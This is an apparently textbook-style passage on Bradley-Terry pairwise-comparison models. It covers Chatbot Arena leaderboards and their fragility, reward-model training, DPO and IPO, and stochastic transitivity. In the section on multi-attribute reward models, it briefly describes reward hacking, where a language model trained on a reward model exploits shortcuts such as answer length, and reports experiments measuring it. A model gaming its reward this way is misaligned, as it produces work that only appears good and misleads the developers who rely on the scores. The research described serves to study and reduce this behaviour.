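Studies in education often use far fewer comparisons. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 101 data sets, mostly from teachers comparing pupils' work, which found that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale. A scale is reliable in this sense if the differences between items are large relative to the error. Even against evenly matched opponents of known utility, ten comparisons leave a standard error of 0.63. That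 may be small enough for essays whose utilities span several units, but it is far too large for ranking chatbots that differ by a tenth of a unit.

The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. Suppose that 20 evenly matched items share 1,900 comparisons, divided equally among the pairs that the designer decides to compare:

| Design | Pairs compared | Comparisons per pair | Standard error of the least certain difference |
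|---|---|---|---|
| Every item against every other | 190 | 10 | 0.20 |
| One central item against each of the rest | 19 | 100 | 0.28 |
| Two groups of ten, all pairs within each group and one pair between them | 91 | 21 | 0.52 |
| A chain, each item against the next | 19 | 100 | 0.87 |

The chain is worst because errors accumulate along it. In the design with two groups, every estimated difference between the groups depends on a single pair. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves a general version of this result for both the Bradley-Terry and the equal-variance probit models, assuming that the utilities lie within a known range. With $n$ items and $N$ comparisons, the total squared error under the best designs is proportional to $n^2/N$, so the average error per item stays the same if $N$ grows in proportion to $n$. For the chain and the two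 weakly linked groups, the worst-case error grows at least as fast as $n^3/N$.

Shah and colleagues show that some sparse graphs without bottlenecks, called expanders, do as well as comparing every pair, up to a constant factor. Giving each item a few randomly chosen opponents usually produces an expander. If the designer instead selects each pair independently at random, the graph needs about $\tfrac{1}{2} n \log n$ pairs before it is likely to be connected. For 1,000 items, that is about 3,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs. Fang and colleagues survey theoretical results showing that maximum likelihood estimates become accurate for every item at roughly this density.

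### Choosing pairs as the results come in

Even matches provide the most information, so a good rule for choosing comparisons favours items whose current estimates are close. It must also keep the graph well connected, because comparing each item only with its neighbours in the ranking produces the chain.

Webb and Picinali propose Sort-MST, which aims to do both. In each round it links all the items in a tree, favouring pairs with similar Elo scores. They compared it with five other methods in simulated listening tests with 8, 16 or 32 sounds. One of these, Hybrid-MST, is a Bayesian method that maintains a probability distribution over the utilities and picks the pairs whose results should change that distribution most.

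Hybrid-MST gave the most robust utilities among the established methods. Sort-MST produced the most accurate rankings, and its utilities were about as accurate as Hybrid-MST's. Repeated knockout tournaments did no better than choosing pairs at random, and sometimes worse. When the answers were very noisy, simple matching by score could beat the Bayesian method, perhaps because misleading results distorted the Bayesian method's predictions of which pair would be informative.

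Jayasinghe and colleagues also found that the best rule for choosing pairs depends on the noise. At low to moderate noise, choosing the pair the model was most uncertain about gave the most accurate rankings. At the highest noise levels, a different Bayesian rule did better. It picks the comparison expected to most separate the estimated utilities relative to their uncertainty. In a moderately noisy setting, replacing 30% of the answers with coin tosses had little effect on the rankings.

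Both studies used simulations, so neither shows how well the rules work when judges tire or their standards drift. Adaptive selection can also make results look more reliable than they are. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite the assessment researcher Tom Bramley's warning that adaptive selection inflates the usual reliability statistic for comparative judgement. A simple safeguard is to test the fitted model's predictions on randomly chosen pairs held out from the fitting. Researchers who estimate the utilities of language models also select pairs adaptively.

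### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that the research group LMSYS launched in May 2023, applies these methods to AI models. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site's operators originally used Elo ratings, but found that they varied considerably. They tried tuning $K$, then averaged the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes.

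LMSYS switched its chatbot ranking from Elo to a Bradley-Terry fit in December 2023. Its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that Elo suits players whose skill changes and organisations that update ratings separately, whereas LMSYS had every vote in one place and most of the models it ranked did not change. The ranking barely changed. The main improvement was in the confidence intervals, which had been too wide and now reflected how many votes each model had.

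The site kept the Elo scale, on which a model with a 10-point lead wins 51.4% of the time. Detecting that lead would take about 9,500 votes if the two models were compared directly. If they were compared only with other models whose scores were already well known, each would need about 19,000 votes. When the site switched methods, GPT-4-Turbo was at the top of the table and had 7,007 votes.

Ties need separate treatment because the basic model has no place for them. Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. A fuller model, which Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, gives ties their own probability, highest for evenly matched items:

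$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{s_i s_j}}{s_i + s_j + 2\nu\sqrt{s_i s_j}}$$

The parameter $\nu$ is the odds of a tie between equals, and the data determine it along with the strengths.

### Adjusting for style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. In the regression form of the model, analysts can adjust for this by adding a term for the difference in style:

$$\log \frac{p(i, j)}{p(j, i)} = u_i - u_j + \beta(x_i - x_j)$$

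Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ measure a feature such as the length of each answer, and $\beta$ is its effect on the log-odds. The utilities then compare models as if their answers had the same length. Chatbot Arena's style control does this with terms for length, headings, lists and bold text.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) used similar terms in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, with GPT-4 judging answers on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. A one-standard-deviation difference in length added 0.163 to the longer answer's log-odds of winning, raising its chance in an otherwise even contest from 50% to 54%. GPT-4 also favoured the answer shown second, which gave an unfair advantage to models that often appeared second.

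They also report that GPT-4 favoured models from its own provider by 0.411, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 60%. The comparisons alone cannot establish this because, with GPT-4 as the only judge, a bias towards its provider's models would affect every choice in the same way as if those models were better. Separating the two requires other judges or an outside measure of quality.

Adjusting for length raises a similar problem. If better answers tend to be longer because they are more complete, the adjustment removes some of the credit models deserve for completeness. Style-adjusted utilities therefore measure something different from the raw ones and are not always closer to the truth.

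### What a few votes can change

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's order. Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a Chatbot Arena data set changed which of two versions of GPT-4 came first. In both votes, the version originally in second place had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

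An upset has a large effect on a rating because the fit gave it a low probability. If a model had probability $p$ of winning a comparison but lost, removing that loss raises its utility by roughly $p$ divided by the model's total information. A model with 5,000 votes might have total information of about 1,000. Removing two losses in comparisons it had a 90% chance of winning would then raise its score by about a third of a point on the Elo scale, while the standard error of the score is more than 5 points. If two votes can reverse the order of two models, the models are effectively tied, and a leaderboard should show them as tied.

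Confidence intervals do not remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues found leaderboards on which one model was alone at the top, even allowing for uncertainty, until they removed a small fraction of the votes. MT-Bench was much more robust, since changing the leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 human judgements. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it used expert judges and carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench also has only six models, which makes near-ties at the top less likely.

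### Private tests and uneven sampling

Companies can test several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and release the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if all the versions are equally good, the highest score will overstate their quality, because the company has selected the luckiest result. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

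The platform, now called Arena, replied that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. It estimated that picking the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said that this gain disappears as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 equally good versions is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Singh and colleagues obtained gains of 50 to 100 points in simulations, but their versions differed in quality, so part of the gain came from finding a model that Arena's users actually preferred.

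They also found that models appear at very different rates. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, uneven sampling makes some scores more precise than others but does not systematically raise or lower them. However, it uses votes inefficiently. Katoch and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena's own adaptive sampling method had reduced the number of votes needed by 54%.

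Retiring models is a greater threat to the ranking. Singh and colleagues estimate that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the platform officially listed only 47 as retired. Old and new models may then rarely be compared directly, like the two weakly linked groups in the table of designs. Users' prompts also change over time, so a difference between two scores may partly reflect different prompts.

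LMSYS ran into this problem in 2023, when it began to rate versions of GPT-4 separately. The retired March version scored 1,201 and its June replacement 1,152. The March version might have been better, but it had also never been compared with the newer models, and the users or their prompts might have changed. LMSYS put the March version back online to find out, and after 1,000 new votes it was still performing well.

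## Training neural networks on preferences: reward models and direct preference optimisation

Chatbot Arena ranks a fixed list of models, so it can give each one its own utility. The responses those models write form no such list, since almost every response is new. To score them, developers replace the table of utilities with a function $r(x, y)$, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number. The reward model is the network that computes this function, and in its standard form it keeps the Bradley-Terry choice probability:

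$$p(y_1, y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

### From a table to a function

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts the data used to rank chatbots with the data used to train reward models. One Chatbot Arena data set has over 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In a typical data set for training a reward model, each response appears in a single comparison, so $N$ responses come with only $N/2$ comparisons. The comparison graph consists of separate pairs, each with a unanimous result. If every response had its own utility, no estimate would be finite, and utilities from different pairs could not be compared.

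If a function computes the utilities, all responses share its parameters. In 1973 the statistician Springall wrote each utility as a weighted sum of the item's features, $r = w \cdot f(x, y)$. The difference between two utilities is then $w \cdot (f_1 - f_2)$, so fitting the model is a logistic regression on differences between features. Only the weights have to be estimated from the data, and the model can then score any response with known features, even if nobody has compared it.

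A neural reward model learns the features as well. *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes the usual design, in which developers attach a small linear layer to a trained language model. This layer turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number.

The quality of a reward model's features limits how accurately it can score new responses. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that reinforcement learning makes accurate scoring harder. As the language model changes, its responses move away from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

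### The loss and one training step

Let $y_c$ be the response that the judge chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected, and let $\Delta = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$. The model gives this choice the probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, so each comparison adds one term to the negative log-likelihood:

$$-\log \sigma(\Delta) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

This is the standard reward-model loss. Its slope with respect to $\Delta$ is the logistic one given earlier, $-(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$.

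Suppose the network has two features, accuracy and length, both with weight 0.5. The judge chooses an answer with features (2, 1) over one with features (1, 3). The answers score 1.5 and 2.0, so $\Delta = -0.5$. The model gives the judge's choice a probability of 0.38, and the loss is 0.97.

The slope of the loss with respect to the weights is $-0.62$ times the difference in features, $(1, -2)$. A step of size 0.1 in the opposite direction raises the weight on accuracy to 0.562 and lowers the weight on length to 0.376. The probability of the judge's choice rises to 0.45 and the loss falls to 0.79. The same step also changes the scores of answers that nobody compared:

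| Answer | Accuracy, length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 2, 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Rejected | 1, 3 | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| New, accurate and short | 3, 1 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| New, inaccurate and long | 0, 4 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The chosen answer's score doesn't change, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. The weight on length changed twice as much as the weight on accuracy, because the two answers differed more in length. The judge may have cared only about accuracy, but we can't tell that from one comparison. Training on other comparisons, in which the longer answer is also the more accurate one, has to correct the mistake.

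Training a real network adjusts millions or billions of parameters in this way, including those that produce the features. Lambert reports that developers usually go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

### From video clips to ranked answers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this loss to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which clip showed better behaviour. The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the clip's utility was the sum of those scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

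"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" modifies the Bradley-Terry probability on the assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people keep making errors even when one clip is obviously better. The probability becomes $0.05 + 0.9\,\sigma(\Delta)$, which is the formula for reversed labels given earlier with $\epsilon = 0.05$, so no choice ever has a probability above 95%.

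*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues, applied the approach to GPT-3 to produce the InstructGPT models. People preferred answers from the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The training also included demonstrations of good answers, so the reward model accounts for only part of the improvement.

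For InstructGPT, people ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, but these are far from independent. Lambert explains that the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the pairs into the data as separate examples. The researchers instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step and averaged their losses, which also stopped prompts with long rankings from dominating the training.

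Starling, another early chatbot trained with RLHF, used the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking instead. If the Plackett-Luce model is correct, both methods recover the same utilities given enough data, because the model's probability that one response ranks above another follows the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Bradley-Terry models beside other rewards

Bradley-Terry models are now one of several sources of reward:

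| Source of reward | What it produces | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | A score for the whole response | Choices between responses |
| Outcome reward model | The probability that the final answer is correct | Answers labelled right or wrong |
| Process reward model | A score for each step of reasoning | Labels for individual steps |
| Rule-based check | A pass or fail from a program | Tasks with checkable answers |
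| Written judgement | A language model's verdict, often with reasons | Instructions for judging, sometimes with extra training |

Lambert, whose book came out in print in 2026, says that most preference tuning still uses Bradley-Terry models. Pan and colleagues consider RLHF suitable for broad qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness but not for rigorous reasoning, where developers often use checkable rewards. Together, these accounts suggest that Bradley-Terry models remain standard where quality is a matter of preference and no program can check the answer. Both are overviews, and Pan and colleagues' literature search ended in April 2025, so neither shows what mix of rewards a particular company uses today.

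Written judgements compete with Bradley-Terry models more directly, because they can score the same open-ended responses. Lambert says written judgements tend to do worse on tests of reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports more mixed results, including scores for two 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek models, one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and one that writes a critique before scoring. The Bradley-Terry model did better on a benchmark of human preferences (68.3 against 64.7) and on one of correctness (66.7 against 59.8). The critique-writing model did better on two other benchmarks and had a slightly higher overall score (69.9 against 68.6).

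### Is the Bradley-Terry loss necessary?

Sun and colleagues first ask whether the Bradley-Terry loss can work when each response appears in only one comparison. Their network takes as input a fixed embedding, a list of $d$ numbers representing the prompt and response. If the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding and training comes close to the best possible fit, the error in the predicted choice probabilities shrinks towards zero as the number of comparisons grows.

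The guarantee is very weak for embeddings of realistic dimension. In its simplest form, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the error after $n$ comparisons is proportional to $n^{-b/(b+d)}$, where $b$ measures how smooth the reward is and $d$ is the dimension of the embedding. With $b = 2$ and $d = 10$, halving the bound takes 64 times as many comparisons. With $d = 1{,}000$, a modest dimension for a language model, it takes more than $10^{150}$ times as many. The bound therefore cannot explain why reward models trained on tens of thousands of comparisons succeed. One possible explanation is that quality depends on only a few directions in the embedding.

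The theorem also supports the earlier advice to compare items of similar quality. An error of 0.01 in a choice probability changes the reward difference by 0.04 when the probability is 0.5, but by about 1 when it is 0.99.

They next argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. This is true of best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the pick unchanged.

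In the usual form of RLHF, the ideal policy depends on the differences between scores, not just their order. Suppose three responses start out equally probable and have scores of 2, 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives the best response a probability of 67%. Cubing the scores preserves their order but raises this probability to 99.9%.

If only the ranking of responses matters, the training data don't need to stay in pairs. Sun and colleagues label every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0, train an ordinary classifier on these labels, and use its log-odds as the reward. The classifier estimates how often a response beats a typical alternative, rather than its chance of beating a particular one. Among responses to the same prompt, a better one has a higher chance of winning, so the log-odds rank them correctly. They may not correctly rank responses to different prompts,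 because a mediocre response can win often if the alternatives are bad.

More than 12,000 runs compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers, using six language models and two data sets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. An existing reward model supplied the labels, between 5% and 38% of which were wrong. Each new reward model then picked the response it rated best out of 500, and the existing reward model scored the picks. The classifiers did better overall, and their performance fell less as the labels got worse, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong.

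The simulated judges picked the better response with probability $\sigma(c\,\Delta)$, where $c$ set their accuracy, so they followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The classifiers' advantage must therefore come from how the networks learn from limited, noisy data, and it isn't evidence that human choices depart from the model. The advantage could be smaller or larger with real annotators.

Sun and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The gain was largest when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. Comparisons across prompts would also reduce the freedom to add a different constant to each prompt's scores. But the simulated judge already had a score for every response, whereas a person would have to decide whether a recipe is better than a piece of legal advice, which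 may not be a meaningful question.

### Adding scores for separate qualities

A reward model with a single output can learn shortcuts, such as rewarding length, and a language model trained on it will exploit them, which is known as reward hacking. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, try to prevent this by giving one network two outputs. One is a single score, trained on choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other predicts ratings of several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, and is trained by minimising squared error. Both outputs are computed from the same features, so training on the ratings also changes the features that the Bradley-Terry score uses.

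With a 2-billion-parameter model and 40,000 comparisons, joint training raised the single score's accuracy on RewardBench from 64.2 to 71.0, while the best rival method reached 69.5. The attribute output gained more, with its average rising from 66.0 to 79.9 for a 7-billion-parameter model. This suggests that plentiful comparisons can make up for scarce ratings. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0 and one with 70 billion scored 88.8, which is effectively a tie, although the abstract says the smaller model outperforms the larger one.

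Zhang and colleagues tested for reward hacking by using each model to pick the best of up to 405 responses, then scoring the picks with a separate reward model. On familiar kinds of prompts, the plain Bradley-Terry model's picks got worse as the number of candidates grew, while the joint model's picks kept improving. The joint model also did best on unfamiliar prompts, but there the plain model showed no clear reward hacking once its size increased from 2 to 7 billion parameters, so the problem may be partly due to small model size. The scoring model was also trained on human preferences and may make some of the same errors as the models it scored.

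The paper offers a theorem to explain the result. If the two kinds of label agree on average, a high single score guarantees that the average attribute score is above some minimum. The minimum includes an unspecified constant that could be large enough to make the guarantee uninformative, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

### Ties and graded answers

Judges often say that two options are equally good. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a choice for each option, as Chatbot Arena does. This pulls the two scores together, but the model still cannot predict how often ties will occur.

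The Rao-Kupper model of 1967 does so by adding a threshold $\eta$. A judge picks an item only if its noisy lead exceeds $\eta$, and otherwise declares a tie:

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \sigma(u_i - u_j - \eta), \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \sigma(u_j - u_i - \eta)$$

The rest of the probability goes to a tie. Davidson's model, described earlier, instead gives ties a strength of their own. The two models can agree about evenly matched items and still differ about others. If equal items tie a third of the time in both, they make these predictions for a lead of 2:

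| Model | Better item wins | Tie | Worse item wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 78.7% | 15.0% | 6.3% |
| Davidson | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

In Davidson's model, the odds of a win against a loss are still $e^2$, or 7.4 to 1, so the decisive answers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In Rao and Kupper's model, the odds are 12.4 to 1. An analyst who discards ties therefore makes an assumption that holds in Davidson's model but not in Rao and Kupper's.

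Thresholds can also model graded answers. If one response's utility lead over the other, plus noise, exceeds a high threshold, the annotator answers "much better". If it falls between the low and high thresholds, the annotator answers "slightly better". The thresholds are estimated from the data. Reward-model training rarely uses grades this way, and Lambert says that most developers reduce them to a simple choice between the two responses.

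For Llama 2, Meta used the grades to set a margin $m$ in the loss $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$. If the chosen response is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin might be 3, and the size of the gradient with respect to $\Delta$ then stays above half its maximum until the score gap $\Delta$ reaches 3. The term $\sigma(\Delta - m)$ has the same form as the Rao-Kupper probability of a win, but $m$ depends on the judge's answer instead of being a fixed threshold, so the loss is not the negative log-likelihood of the graded answers under that model. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefits diminished with scale.

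The model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, as described earlier, predicts a distribution over ratings for each response. The probability that response A beats response B is the probability that A's rating is higher when the two ratings vary independently. For example, with three possible ratings:

| Response | Bad | Normal | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
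| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A's rating is higher with probability 0.57, B's is higher with probability 0.13, and the two are equal with probability 0.30. When a judge chose A, training maximises the probability that A's rating is higher, which pushes the two rating distributions apart.

Some training responses also carry a label of good, normal or bad, which moves their probability towards the matching ratings. The labels give the scores a fixed reference point, which choices alone do not provide. They hardly changed accuracy, moving the overall benchmark score by between −0.3 and +0.7 points across four model sizes. Their main benefit is that a user can tell whether a response is good, and not only whether it is better than another.

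### Deriving direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed how to train a language model directly on the comparisons that RLHF uses to fit a reward model.

The derivation starts from the usual objective of RLHF. Take a single prompt and write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the language model, or policy, gives response $y$. Training should raise the average reward without moving far from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

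$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The sum after $\beta$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

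To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Putting this into $J$ gives $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The equation for $r(y)$ expresses the reward as a log-ratio of two policies, but $Z$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels:

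$$r(y_c) - r(y_r) = \beta h, \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) writes the reward difference in the reward-model loss in terms of the optimal policy $\pi^*$, then replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained. The loss becomes $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is the log-ratio of the trained policy's probability to the reference policy's for the chosen response, minus the same log-ratio for the rejected one. Each step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by $\beta(1 - \sigma(\beta h))$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weight. In their tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising text and answering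 single questions.

The value of $h$ shows how far the policy has to move. Training starts with the policy equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $h = 0$ and every choice has a predicted probability of one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, a prediction of 80% requires $h = 13.9$, which means the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must be about a million ($4^{10}$) times their value under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a chosen response of 200 tokens, raising each token's probability by about 7% is enough.

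DPO controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose both start at 2%, and training reduces the chosen response to 1% and the rejected one to 0.1%. The loss falls, although the chosen response is now less likely and the lost probability has moved to responses that nobody judged. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) lists this among DPO's known failures as "likelihood displacement".

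### What a probit link would change

The derivation of the best policy does not depend on a model of how people choose. The link function enters only at the last step, so a probit version of DPO uses the loss $-\log \Phi(\beta h)$. $Z$ still cancels, because the probit model also depends only on differences in reward.

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) interpret the Gumbel noise in the Bradley-Terry model and the Gaussian noise in the probit model as each annotator's personal bias. Under this interpretation, every annotator chooses consistently, and randomness comes only from which annotator sees the pair.

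If people prefer one response in a pair with probability $p$, the best policy under any link $F$ has $h = F^{-1}(p)/\beta$ for that pair. Because $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ grows more slowly than the log-odds as $p$ approaches 1, a probit link would move the policy less on lopsided pairs. The difference is large at $p = 0.99$, but $h$ grows without limit under both links as $p$ approaches 1.

### Unanimous labels and identity preference optimisation

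Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO is prone to overfitting. If everyone prefers response A to response B, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then never produces B, however large $\beta$ is and however often the original model would have produced it. The KL penalty restrains the policy less as people's preferences approach unanimity.

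True unanimity may be rare, but a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. Standard RLHF has the same problem in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is milder in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its score differences finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise.

An alternative is to maximise a more general objective, the average of $\Psi(p(y, y'))$ minus the KL penalty, where $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ comes from the model that supplied the training responses, and $\Psi$ is an increasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, averaging over $y'$ gives $r(y)$ minus a constant, so the objective reduces to that of RLHF and DPO. The trouble arises because the log-odds have no upper limit. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets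 $\Psi(p) = p$, so the average is the policy's chance of winning, which cannot exceed 1.

IPO also trains directly on comparisons. Its loss is the average squared distance between $h$ and $I/\beta$, where $I$ is 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Each comparison counts once in each order, and swapping the responses changes the sign of $h$. The average of the two terms is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{\beta}\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \text{a constant}$$

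The loss therefore pulls $h$ towards the finite target $1/(2\beta)$ and penalises the policy for overshooting it. With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5, and reaching it makes the odds of the chosen response about 150 times their original value.

The table shows how much the best policy would multiply the odds of A over B if these were the only two responses and appeared equally often in the data. The units are chosen so that all three methods agree when 80% of people prefer A:

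| People who prefer A | DPO (logistic) | DPO with a probit link | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 99% | 99 | 46 | 9.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 162 | 10.0 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | 10.1 |

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) barely distinguishes a response preferred 99% of the time from one preferred 99.9% of the time. This is an advantage if the difference is sampling noise, but a drawback if near-unanimity reflects something important, such as the rejected response being dangerous rather than merely worse. IPO's results also depend on which responses are in the data, because it maximises the chance of beating those responses rather than estimating a utility for each one.

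### Replies and later findings

One reply is that a network cannot fit each comparison separately. If similar pairs have conflicting labels, widening the gap for one pair raises the loss on another, which can keep $h$ finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that stopping training early also helps. They tested IPO on simple problems with a few possible actions, so their results show how the failure happens but not how much it matters for language models.

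Another remedy, label smoothing, keeps the logistic link but treats each label as, say, 95% certain, so the loss is lowest at a finite score difference, $\log 19$ or about 2.9. Allowing for random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, caps the predicted probability at 95%, but the likelihood of a unanimous label still rises as the difference grows. In Zhang and colleagues' reward-model tests, smoothing raised the RewardBench average from 68.2 to 70.6 with 400,000 comparisons but lowered it from 64.2 to 61.1 with 40,000.

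Raheja and Pochhi identify a problem with DPO that IPO's change to the loss does not solve. Both methods usually learn from a fixed set of comparisons, and the link between their losses and the KL penalty holds only at the best policy, not throughout training. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem that such methods need data covering the responses of every policy they might reach, whereas reinforcement learning, which generates new responses during training, needs data covering only the best policy's responses.

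Collecting new comparisons during training changes which policy IPO learns. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) describes a 2024 result that IPO is equivalent to seeking a Nash equilibrium by self-play when it learns from comparisons between the current policy's own responses. Without the KL penalty, this equilibrium is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy exists even if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can represent.

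## Transitivity: can one ordering explain the choices?

Giving every item a utility puts them all in one order. If judges usually choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no order matches their choices. Even without such a cycle, choices can be too inconsistent for the standard models, so researchers distinguish three forms of consistency.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose that judges choose $i$ over $j$ at least half the time, and $j$ over $k$ at least half the time. Each form of stochastic transitivity sets a minimum for how often they must choose $i$ over $k$:

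| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak | $p(i, k) \ge 1/2$ |
| Moderate | $p(i, k) \ge \min\{p(i, j),\, p(j, k)\}$ |
| Strong | $p(i, k) \ge \max\{p(i, j),\, p(j, k)\}$ |

The conditions need no questionnaire, and *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* applies them to worms choosing between odours.

In the A-B-C table, A beat B in 80% of comparisons, B beat C in 70% and A beat C in 60%. These rates satisfy the weak form of transitivity but violate the moderate form, which requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time, and the strong form, which requires at least 80%.

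With only ten comparisons per pair, this could easily be chance. Suppose the true rate were 70% for all three pairs, which would satisfy every form of transitivity. The expected count would be 7 wins for each pair, compared with the observed 8, 7 and 6, and A would win at least two fewer comparisons against C than against B 23% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair, the same observed percentages would give a gap of 20 wins, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

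### What each model guarantees

The Bradley-Terry model and Case V of the probit model both imply the strong form. If $u_i \ge u_j \ge u_k$, then $u_i - u_k$ is the sum of $u_i - u_j$ and $u_j - u_k$. Both differences are nonnegative, so their sum is at least as large as either. Since $F$ is increasing, $p(i, k)$ is at least as large as $p(i, j)$ and $p(j, k)$. The argument works for any increasing link function, so it covers every model with equal, independent noise.

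Gaussian noise with unequal variances does not imply the strong form. Let A, B and C have means of 1, 0 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, 0 and 1, so that B makes exactly the same impression every time. Then

$$p(A, B) = \Phi(1) = 0.84, \qquad p(B, C) = \Phi(0) = 0.5, \qquad p(A, C) = \Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 0.76$$

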